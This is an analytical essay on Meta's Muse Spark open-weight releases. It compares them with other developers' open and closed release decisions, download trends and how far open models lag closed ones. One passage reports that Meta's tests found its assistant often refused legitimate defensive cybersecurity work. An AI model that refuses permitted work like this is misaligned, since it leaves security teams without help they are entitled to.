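Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, and Lambert agreed. That claim leaves out Chinese models, which have mostly been the strongest open-weight ones. Six weeks earlier, Wang had made a broader claim for the closed Muse Spark 1.3, calling it better than any current Chinese model, competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at coding. Constantin warned that such comparisons are hard to check. But Wang was willing to compare his models with Chinese ones, so Meta probably had no clear lead over the best of them to advertise for Muse Spark Open.

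According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3. A base model is the product of the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and picks up most of its knowledge. The two models differ in the later training that makes a base model follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open therefore gets the results of much of the training that went into Muse Spark 1.3.

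Muse Wonder, which Meta built on a larger base model, is further from Muse Spark Open. Meta compared its fuller version, Muse Wonder Full, with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had concentrated on in later training and on tasks it had not. For a given score on the first group, Muse Wonder Full did better on the second than the results for 1.3 would predict. Meta attributed this to the stronger base model. If that is right, the gap between Meta's best open and closed models is wider than ordinary benchmarks suggest, and outsiders can't easily close it by fine-tuning Muse Spark Open.

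Meta had not decided by 2 September whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, and it announced no decision when it published the weights of 1.2 in October. Wang said that month that Meta would keep its strongest model closed, but 1.3 was no longer the strongest, so his remark did not settle whether Meta would release it. If Meta follows the same pattern, 1.3 is the obvious next release.

The shared base makes it harder to justify withholding 1.3 on biological grounds. If most of what a model knows about viruses comes from the first stage of training, people who have Muse Spark Open already have most of that knowledge. Later training could still have made 1.3 more dangerous, particularly by improving its hacking, where practice on long tasks helps a great deal. It could also just have made 1.3 a better product.

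European law gives Meta little reason to open 1.3. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk, and 1.3 is probably strong enough to be classed that way.

### What had changed since Wang's explanation

In May, Wang said that Meta had withheld Muse Spark's weights because the model triggered the company's risk checks. In October, Meta released the weights of a later, more capable model from the same family. If both decisions rested on safety, Meta must have changed the model, the thresholds or its judgement of what met them.

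Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training after the main training. According to PyTorch's account, which Meta's own team wrote, this made the model more robust against misuse when it runs without the filters and monitoring that surround Meta's closed models. Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured".

This is sensible before publishing weights, because most people who download a model will never try to retrain it. But some will, and in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments this kind of protection failed sooner than data filtering did. Muse Spark Open has the same base model as 1.3, so Meta does not seem to have built a separate base for it with dangerous biology filtered out of the training data.

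Meta may also have changed the thresholds. It called its rules the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in Muse Glimmer's model card in August, but by mid-October it was using the name Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. In the release announcement, Meta did not explain whether anything besides the name had changed. It referred readers to a separate post, *Developing capable models responsibly*, for the framework and the particular risks of open weights.

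If the April rules on open releases still applied, Meta's staff had to retrain the model themselves and test that version. Either its refusals survived this retraining unusually well, or the staff judged the model acceptable without them, perhaps because equally helpful models were already freely available. Meta announced the result but did not say which reason it relied on.

There are some signs that Meta's judgement had shifted. In August it cited other open models in explaining why Muse Glimmer was safe to release, and Zuckerberg argued that people may be overestimating the biological danger. Meta also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 two months before it announced that the altered model had passed. It may have had good preliminary results by then, and the wording "a version of" left it free to change the model or leave things out. But a company whose decision depended on the tests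 would more naturally have said that it hoped to publish the weights if the model passed.

Meta also published its evidence in an odd order. It dated its evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, to 9 July, the day the model went on sale. For Muse Spark Open, it put detailed results in a model card and said the full evaluation report would be "available soon". A full report before release would have been more useful for the open model, because Meta can't recall weights once they are released.

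The extra training is therefore the only change that Meta has clearly described. On its own, it probably would not have been enough to bring a high-risk model within the April rules, unless it held up much better than earlier methods. Meta's judgement probably changed too, partly because Chinese models had become stronger. Results from a deliberately retrained version of Muse Spark Open would show whether this conclusion is unfair to Meta.

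### The explanations and the releases

Politics also seems to have played a part, which no one would have expected from the four explanations of the retreat. Nolan described the essay as part of a coordinated media campaign, and suggested that open releases would give Meta an argument for government support as well as a way to regain momentum. In the essay, Zuckerberg asked Washington to loosen the restrictions on training data that he thought held American open models back, and to protect developers' freedom to learn from other companies' models by distillation. He can make those requests more persuasively if Meta is publishing the leading American open model. This motive is closest to the commercial explanation, but it gives Meta a reason to publish weights, and to keep doing so even when a release earns it nothing directly.

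The timing best fits a commercial policy, because Meta published the strong model when it had two better ones to sell. A safety policy could have led to the same date by coincidence, since the extra training and tests took time, but it doesn't explain the commercial conditions in the licence.

| Explanation of the retreat | What it predicted for 2026 | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta had always decided case by case | More open releases, with a reason for each model that stayed closed | Zuckerberg promised open Muse models on the day of the closed launch in April, and Meta released two. Wang gave reasons for closing Muse Spark and Muse Wonder; in September Meta was undecided about 1.3 | Good, though almost any mixture would have fitted |
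| Safety | Weaker models first; a strong one only after Meta showed that its weights were acceptably safe even if someone retrained it | Muse Glimmer came first, rated moderate or lower. Muse Spark Open had extra safety training and met Meta's thresholds, but Meta promised the weights before announcing that it had passed, and did not explain in the announcement how it fared against retraining | Partial |
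| Commercial interest | The best model stays closed; older or smaller ones come out once Meta has something better to sell, with limits on commercial use | Muse Wonder stayed closed. Muse Spark Open came out three days after it, with commercial limits, though seven other companies could sell access to the open model at once | Strong, apart from the hosting companies |
| Llama 4's failure | A return to open weights once the new lab had proved itself, with no lasting reason to hold back the best model | Zuckerberg linked the return to the new lab being up and running, but Meta kept its best model closed even after its models had caught up with its rivals' | Good for the pause, poor for what followed |

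## Other developers that closed their best models

In February 2025 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would publish the weights of each Grok model once the next one was fully out. Meta did much the same in October 2026, when it published Muse Spark 1.2 after launching two better models. Several other developers published weights early in their history and then kept their best models closed. If most of them did so for the same reason, Meta is somewhat more likely to have had that reason too.

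### OpenAI, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its research. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote more convincing text than any public model of the time, but published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media.

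It published the larger versions in steps: 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a staged release is meant to give the developer time between steps to watch for misuse and study possible harms.

OpenAI worked with outside partners to study GPT-2 before publishing the largest version. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the largest. Other partners showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

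Withholding the model was also becoming less effective. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. Some researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Still, its safety rationale is the most believable of those covered here, because OpenAI had no product to protect in February 2019 and published the model once the evidence looked reassuring.

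In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, only through an API, and soon began charging for access. OpenAI explained in its announcement that sales would pay for research, that the model was too big for most people to run, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the API. Zuckerberg also mentioned size and safety when he answered the JPMorgan analyst five years later. In September 2020 OpenAI granted Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

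In July 2022 a large group of volunteer researchers released BLOOM, an open model about the same size as GPT-3 but weaker. OpenAI had published GPT-2 after others caught up, but it did not do the same with GPT-3, which by then had paying customers.

In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld even the model's size and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of one safety risk, in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat. Participants with GPT-4 and the internet did slightly better than those with only the internet, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

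OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. Just over six months earlier, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger, closed model.

### Mistral

Two of the three founders of the French company Mistral came from Meta, where they had worked on the first Llama. Mistral became known in 2023 for small models that anyone could use and sell. On 26 February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft and launched Mistral Large, which customers could use only through Mistral or Microsoft's cloud. Mistral ranked the model second to GPT-4 among those available through an API.

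Many developers complained that Mistral had abandoned them. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied that the company was still committed to open-weight models and asked for patience because it had little computing power. He presented sales of closed models as a way to pay for research and did not claim that Mistral Large was dangerous.

Mistral kept its best model closed for five months. In July 2024, a day after Meta released its 405-billion-parameter Llama model, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2 under a licence that allowed research but required commercial users to pay. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3 with almost no restrictions on use.

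Mistral first offered Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion weights, as an API preview on 6 October 2026. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities would test it for about three weeks before the company published the weights. Mistral kept roughly to this schedule, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

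The company also spent those weeks making the model stronger. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral reported that the final version refused 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, though that figure does not cover versions that other people retrain. According to Franzen, the company argues that such a model should still be published because security teams cannot depend on closed providers whose filters may refuse legitimate defensive work. Meta's tests had found that its assistant often refused such work.

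Mistral also has a commercial reason to publish its weights, because it sells "sovereign AI" to governments and companies that want to run models on their own computers. And it gave up less by publishing than a leading laboratory would have. In blind code comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred the closed Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases.

### Alibaba

The Chinese company Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models openly, but it kept the top tier, called Max, closed from January 2025. It did so even when Max models were not exceptional. Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored slightly below a much smaller open-weight Qwen model on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. A later closed model ranked seventh on the same index, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

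In August 2026, Alibaba changed course and published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a few weeks after its Chinese rival Moonshot released Kimi K3, the best open-weight model up to then. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the model ranked fifth overall on the index and second among open-weight models. The downloadable version handled only text and could not take in the full million tokens that the paid version could.

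Before the Qwen model's release, TechNode reported in *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) that Alibaba planned to take a share of large commercial users' revenue. The licence Alibaba chose required a company to negotiate separate terms if it earned more than $50 million a year from selling access to the model or from a coding assistant built on it.

Three months later Alibaba closed its flagship again, launching Qwen4-Max through its own services on 16 November 2026. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary, notes that Alibaba's announcement promised open weights for smaller Qwen4 models but did not mention any for Max. The model was competitive but did not clearly lead, coming first on 4 of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published.

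Alibaba had also made the new model less useful to attackers. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company removed training data meant to improve attack skills, kept data on finding and fixing flaws, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These precautions would have made an open release safer. Alibaba had an obvious chance to say that it kept the weights private because the model was still too dangerous, but it did not.

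The company had much to gain from selling access. Its quarterly revenue from AI products, reported that month, reached 17.92 billion yuan (about $2.67 billion) after more than three years of growth above 100% a year, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). But Alibaba's AI business was also growing fast in August, when it published Qwen3.8-Max. It may have published that model mainly to respond to Moonshot, or it may have later regretted giving so much away.

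### xAI

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding commitment to openness. On 17 March his company xAI published the weights of Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter model that performed well below GPT-4. Eleven days later xAI announced Grok-1.5 but kept its weights private.

xAI published Grok 2 in August 2025, a year after launching it. Grok 3 and Grok 4 had both come out in the meantime. The licence barred people from using Grok 2 to train other large models, which would protect xAI from competitors but does nothing about weapons or hacking.

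Musk's rule was based on whether a model's successor was ready, regardless of how dangerous the model was. The rule reduces risk as a side effect and costs very little in lost sales, because by the time an old model is released, people can usually download something as good.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot, which kept publishing

DeepSeek is the best-known counterexample. A Chinese hedge fund finances it, so it has depended less than most start-ups on selling access to its models. In January 2025 it published the weights of R1 under a licence that let anyone use and sell the model. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best available reasoning model on DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage when technology is changing so quickly. He also thought that publishing attracted talented people and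 earned their respect.

DeepSeek evidently released its models without waiting for strong safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2025 that R1 had done worse than almost any model his company had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons, though he did not think it was dangerous yet. In Mistral's tests in October 2026, the later DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 51% of malicious cybersecurity requests, while Kimi K3 refused 94%. Anthropic and Mistral both compete with DeepSeek. DeepSeek has kept publishing strong models, including V4.1 Flash, which Mistral listed among the leading open-weight models.

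Moonshot moved in the opposite direction to Meta, keeping its main models closed until it released Kimi K2 openly in July 2025. An engineer at the company wrote that month that the open release had won K2 a reputation it would not have earned as a closed service, and that outsiders had quickly produced useful versions of it. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, but its licence restricts some commercial use. A company that sells access to the model and makes more than $20 million a year from it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, which may take up to 30%, according to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026).

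Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model was built on the same base as Kimi K3, and praises Moonshot's frank account of how it measured and then reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company did this by removing cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for Kimi K3.

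Removing the material took away about a sixth of the increase in hacking ability since Kimi K3. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, eleven days after releasing the model through its apps and API. Anyone can now try to restore the missing skills by fine-tuning a model that is already far better at hacking than the last one.

### The cases side by side

| Model | How near the frontier | What the developer did | Reason it gave | What it did later |
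|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-2, 2019 | Leading at launch | Published the smallest version and withheld the rest | Misuse | Published every size within nine months |
| OpenAI GPT-3, 2020 | Leading | Sold access | Income, size and misuse | Kept it closed after others published models as large |
| OpenAI GPT-4, 2023 | Leading | Sold access and withheld technical details | Competition and safety | Published gpt-oss in 2025, with stronger closed models on sale |
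| Mistral Large, 2024 | Second, among models with an API, by Mistral's ranking | Sold access | Paying for research | Published Large 2 after five months, then Large 3 and Large 4 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Fifth on Artificial Analysis' index | Published a reduced version of its best model | Unclear; it followed Kimi K3 | Closed the next flagship |
| Alibaba Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | First on 4 of 16 tests | Sold access | None in its announcement | Promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models |
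| xAI Grok 2, 2024 | Competitive with leading models | Sold access | Musk wanted a successor out first | Published it after a year |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Close to the best | Published it | Ecosystem, talent and respect | Kept publishing |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro, autumn 2026 | Near the best on coding tests | Published it after removing attack material | Limiting misuse, for the removal | Too recent to tell |
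| Meta Muse Spark, April 2026 | Fourth on the index | Offered it in Meta's products | Biological and other risks, according to Wang | Published version 1.2 after two better ones |

Six other companies are a small sample, and people remember most of them because they publicly changed their policies. Anthropic attracts little comment for keeping its best models closed, since it has always done so, and few people write about a minor laboratory that keeps publishing its models. The companies also watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. R1 influenced Altman, and Kimi K3 probably influenced Alibaba.

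Their stated reasons also call for caution, because claiming to protect the public or to believe in openness makes a developer look good. Less flattering reasons are more believable. For example, Sutskever had nothing obvious to gain by admitting that competition mattered more than safety in OpenAI's decision to keep details of GPT-4 secret.

### Whether developers close as they near the frontier

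The actions of OpenAI, Mistral and Meta all support this claim. Mistral provides two examples, since it closed a model that it ranked second in the world and published Large 4 when it was well behind.

The Chinese companies do not fit the pattern of closing models once they are close to the best. Alibaba closed Qwen3-Max when it was no better than an open Qwen model, then published Qwen3.8-Max, which ranked fifth on Artificial Analysis' index in August 2026. DeepSeek published R1 when it was close to the best. Moonshot published Kimi K3, which scored 60 on the index that month, against 58 for Qwen3.8-Max and 57 for Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2. That score put Kimi K3 in the top four, about where Muse Spark, which Meta also kept closed, had been in April.

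A better rule may be that developers close their best models when they expect to earn more from selling access than from the users and goodwill that open weights would bring. A Chinese company may need open weights to win foreign customers who do not want to send their data to China. Mistral's customers want to control their own models. OpenAI had no difficulty finding users. This rule fits most cases, but a rule is easy to fit to ten cases after seeing them. The rule also does not explain why Alibaba changed its mind twice in four months.

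Moonshot's licence also weakens any claim that commercial pressure forces developers to close their models. A company that takes a share from large resellers can publish its best model and still be paid by many of the businesses that profit from it. Meta could have tried this with Muse Spark in April 2026, but it may have thought that fees from hosting companies would not make up for strengthening rival assistants.

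None of these other developers closed its best model because the previous one had failed. When they were behind, they tended to release their weights openly, as Moonshot did with K2 after losing attention to DeepSeek, and as Mistral did with Large 4. Meta's turn to closed weights after Llama 4 was therefore unusual, and the idea that failure leads directly to closed weights is the one this comparison supports least.

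### Whether stated safety reasons track measured risk

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 roughly followed the evidence about harm. The company was worried at first, collected evidence, found little harm and published the model. Before deciding whether to release gpt-oss, it tested versions it had deliberately made dangerous. The link between evidence and release is much weaker for GPT-4. OpenAI's later study found little sign of biological danger, but the company still did not publish the model. OpenAI might answer that the study covered only one risk, and that offering the model through an API also protected people against risks it had not yet measured.

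Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro despite knowing that the model had scored 81% on the company's hacking test. The following month, Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed even though it had taken similar precautions against hacking, including removing material from the model, so the precautions cannot explain why only Moonshot released its weights. Qwen4-Max could have been more dangerous in some way that Alibaba did not disclose, but it scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of coding agents, compared with 67.2 for Kimi K3.1, according to Alibaba's own chart.

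Developers also do not consistently allow more time for outside testing of riskier models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that serious research on social harms usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. OpenAI took nine months over the release of GPT-2, which could barely keep an essay on topic. Moonshot took eleven days for a model that could write working exploits, and Mistral took three weeks for one it was promoting for cybersecurity. Competition between open-weight developers now puts those that delay at a disadvantage.

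Meta documented its safety reason better than most. It published its high rating for Muse Spark's biological and chemical risk two weeks before Wang gave that risk as a reason for withholding the weights, whereas OpenAI published its study of GPT-4 ten months after releasing the model. Yet Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which did about as well as Muse Spark on Meta's own biology tests. Moonshot may have been reckless, in which case Meta was right to be more careful. But Meta then published the weights of a stronger version of Muse Spark, three days after it had Muse Wonder to sell. In that respect it behaved more like xAI than like OpenAI in 2019.

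## What Meta's retreat changed for open-weight releases

When Meta turned to closed models in 2025, it was already no longer the best source of open ones. Its retreat could still have reduced the number of strong models developers could download, or changed which companies supplied them. It could also have changed what developers and governments consider normal for model releases. Download counts and benchmark scores give a fair idea of the effects on supply. The effect on norms is harder to judge because few people who argue about open weights cite Meta's decision as a reason for their views.

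### Who supplies open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most detailed counts, covering about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. It measures downloads by requests for a model's files and credits each model to the country where its developer has its headquarters. It also counts derivatives, the versions that other people make by fine-tuning a model. By its count, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, just as Zuckerberg published his memo. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million.

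That coincidence is misleading because a running total changes slowly, and the trends behind it had turned much earlier. The best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024, almost a year before the memo, and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% to 69%.

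Llama's use also fell sharply on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models run by many hosts. In January 2025 Llama accounted for 37.4% of the text handled by OpenRouter's ten most popular open models, but by August its share was zero. Lambert and Brand say the collapse began with the release of Llama 4. Their figures cover only each month's top ten, so a few people may still have been using Llama there.

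Most people download small models, so closing a flagship is unlikely to have caused the fall in downloads. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads in the report. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three Chinese developers combined. The smallest Llama 4 model has 109 billion weights, so Meta had already left the most popular sizes to Alibaba in April 2025, months before the memo.

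People kept using existing Llama models. Total Llama downloads rose from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, so nearly a third of the March total came after Meta's retreat. In May 2026, an 8-billion-weight Llama model from July 2024 was still the most downloaded model of its size.

These download counts may overstate growth since July 2025, because Lambert and Brand filtered suspicious spikes out of the data only up to that month. Automated tests also download small models repeatedly, which probably inflates Qwen's count.

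*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted downloads more strictly, allowing one per user per day and ignoring models with fewer than 200 downloads. It covered all kinds of AI model on Hugging Face, including image generators. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. Unaffiliated individuals and international online groups had more than half.

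The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives very different figures from the same project, 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. The difference may come from whether downloads of altered Qwen models are credited to Alibaba or to the people who altered them. China is ahead in both sets of figures, and the data end only weeks after Zuckerberg's memo. Longpre and colleagues also found that the combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI had been falling since 2022, when image generators drew many independent developers to the site.

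The shift to Chinese suppliers continued after Meta changed course. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies built seven of those eight. Meta's absence may have widened the lead these companies already had.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, it works out how long ago closed models were at about the same level as the best open model. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it found an average of four months.

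The two averages are too close to show that anything changed, especially as Epoch calculated them in slightly different ways. Both also count an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better, which favors open models. If catching up required the higher score, the 2026 lag would be six months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index, from Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he counted the days between the release of the first public closed model to reach its score and the release of the open model's weights. Governments have made similar comparisons of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

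| Who measured | What they measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 71 days |
| | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
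| | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for earlier open models |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's latest model came out slightly closer to the frontier than Llama 3.1 did when Meta was the leading open developer. Epoch AI rates Llama 3.1 higher, as level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. By these estimates, Moonshot, a Chinese company, now publishes models about as close to the frontier as Meta's best once were, or a couple of months further behind.

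These estimates probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. It found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, six months before Meta changed its policy.

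The best American open model is further behind closed models than the best Chinese one. On 3 December 2026, the best open model overall was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that closed models had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. A start-up willing to run a Chinese model has lost little since Meta's open models were at their best, but a company whose customers forbid Chinese models has to use one that is about three months further behind.

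### The model Meta held back

Averages can hide the effect of a single decision. Meta's decision not to release Muse Spark openly made a difference for a while, because the model was better than any that people could download.

Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of what open-weight users missed. Muse Spark scored 155.1. Kimi K2.6, a leading open model that Moonshot released twelve days later, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 that month. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the gap between the best open model and GPT-5.5 Pro would have been about four points instead of about eight.

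Closed models had passed Kimi K2.6's score by November 2025 and Muse Spark's by February 2026. If Meta had released Muse Spark openly, open models would therefore have trailed by roughly two months in April 2026 instead of five. The uncertainty ranges for the two models' scores overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller.

Meta's decision kept a better model from open-weight users for about three months, assuming that Meta could have published Muse Spark safely. The gap ended in July 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3, which scored higher than Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2 on Artificial Analysis' index. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, called Kimi K3 clearly the strongest open model ever released.

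A capable open model from Meta might have had wider effects than its score suggests. Researchers and other developers could have distilled it or built on it, as they did with Llama, and American companies that avoided Chinese models would have gained the most. They had to wait until October for Muse Spark Open.

### American releases after Llama

OpenAI had announced in March 2025 that an open-weight model was coming, so gpt-oss was not a reply to Zuckerberg's memo, although it was released six days later. Shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Altman had spoken of being on the wrong side of history, which suggests that DeepSeek's release influenced OpenAI instead.

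American open models found many users. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of similarly sized models at the same age, so that new and large models are not at a disadvantage. Six months after its release, the larger gpt-oss model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its class. Downloads of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super started almost as fast. Developers evidently still wanted large American models, and Meta had left other companies to supply them.

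However, the newcomers are small compared with what Meta had built up. From August 2025 to March 2026, people downloaded Nvidia's models 30.7 million times, those of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI 14.8 million times and IBM's 8.6 million times. In the last six months of that period, Llama gained about 150 million downloads without a new release.

American developers talk about China more than Meta when they explain why they publish weights. Lambert and Brand write that a wave of capable Chinese models in the summer of 2025 prompted the first memo of the ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for American open models. In a July 2026 open letter, 25 technology companies argued that American leadership in AI depends on an open-model ecosystem, according to *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI* (Prior, 2026). At the time, officials in Washington were considering restrictions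 on Chinese models.

Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026 and likewise pitched the model as an American alternative to Chinese models, The Rundown AI reported that month. By Raschka's figures, Ergo became the leading American open model, a title Meta had claimed for Muse Spark Open seven weeks earlier. Amazon may have seen an opportunity because Meta no longer published its best models, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

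### Whether the United States lost its main defender of open models

Lambert is the best-known proponent of this view. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes 2025 as the year that "saw the end of Llama", after which Qwen became the default choice for many uses. In his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert argued that the United States is losing its hold on AI science because its laboratories are so closed. He thinks openness helps safety and long-term innovation, partly because students and academics learn from models they can inspect.

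His timeline of important open models in the same lecture includes nothing from Meta after July 2024. If that is right, Meta stopped leading open development a year before it stopped promising to publish its best models, and by then it was already a much weaker defender of open models.

Lambert also doubts that Meta was ever defending a principle. He sorts supporters of open models by motive and puts Meta under "capitalism", next to investors, because a large company may want to commoditise its complements. He lists scientific progress, freedom and the fear of concentrated power as separate motives. On this view, there is less reason to treat the retreat as a defeat for the principle of openness, since Meta had merely stopped benefiting from it.

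Zuckerberg's political influence was harder to replace than Meta's models. He could speak to governments as the head of one of the world's largest companies, which no one at the Allen Institute for AI can do. But he never argued for closed models in general, and by August 2026 he was campaigning for open ones again. The signatories of the July 2026 letter had publicly supported open models before he resumed.

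### Whether an advocate had accepted a limit

People who worry about misuse can read the retreat differently, as a sign that even Zuckerberg thought some models too dangerous to publish. On that reading, the disagreement is about where to limit open releases, not whether to limit them. His July 2025 memo and Wang's later explanation of Muse Spark both support this reading. The retreat would then be a useful precedent for anyone asking other developers to set limits.

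Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, disagrees. His company used the open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and he says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Both are discussing open weights in general, not Meta.

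Meta's decision to withhold the model became a much weaker precedent in October 2026, when the company published a stronger version of it. Meta may still have a limit, but outsiders can't tell from its releases where that limit is. A limit that only one company observes delays access to a capability only until a competitor publishes it, and other developers did not stop at the level Meta seemed to have chosen. Epoch AI reported that same month that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

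### Whether tiered release became normal

The most modest of the three readings, that tiered release replaced default openness, best fits what Meta has done since 2025.

Mozilla's ranking of leading models on 1 September 2026 used a separate label, alongside open and closed, for models with "weights promised, not shipped". At the time, Meta had promised the weights for Muse Spark 1.2 but had not released them.

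Licences for the strongest open models have also become stricter. Lambert lists several with what he calls revenue gates, which require a separate agreement from any business above a certain size. The Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open licences both set the threshold at $20 million for companies that sell access to the model, and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, uses the same figure. GLM-5.3's licence requires companies with more than $10 billion to pass a security review, though its predecessor came with almost no conditions. Lambert notes that courts have not tested much of this licensing.

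The trend began before Meta joined it. Moonshot published its licence for Kimi K3 three months before Meta published the one for Muse Spark Open, and Google, Alibaba and xAI were already using tiered release when Zuckerberg wrote his memo. Some developers have moved the other way. For Gemma 4, Google replaced its own restrictive terms with the same standard licence that Meta later chose for Muse Glimmer.

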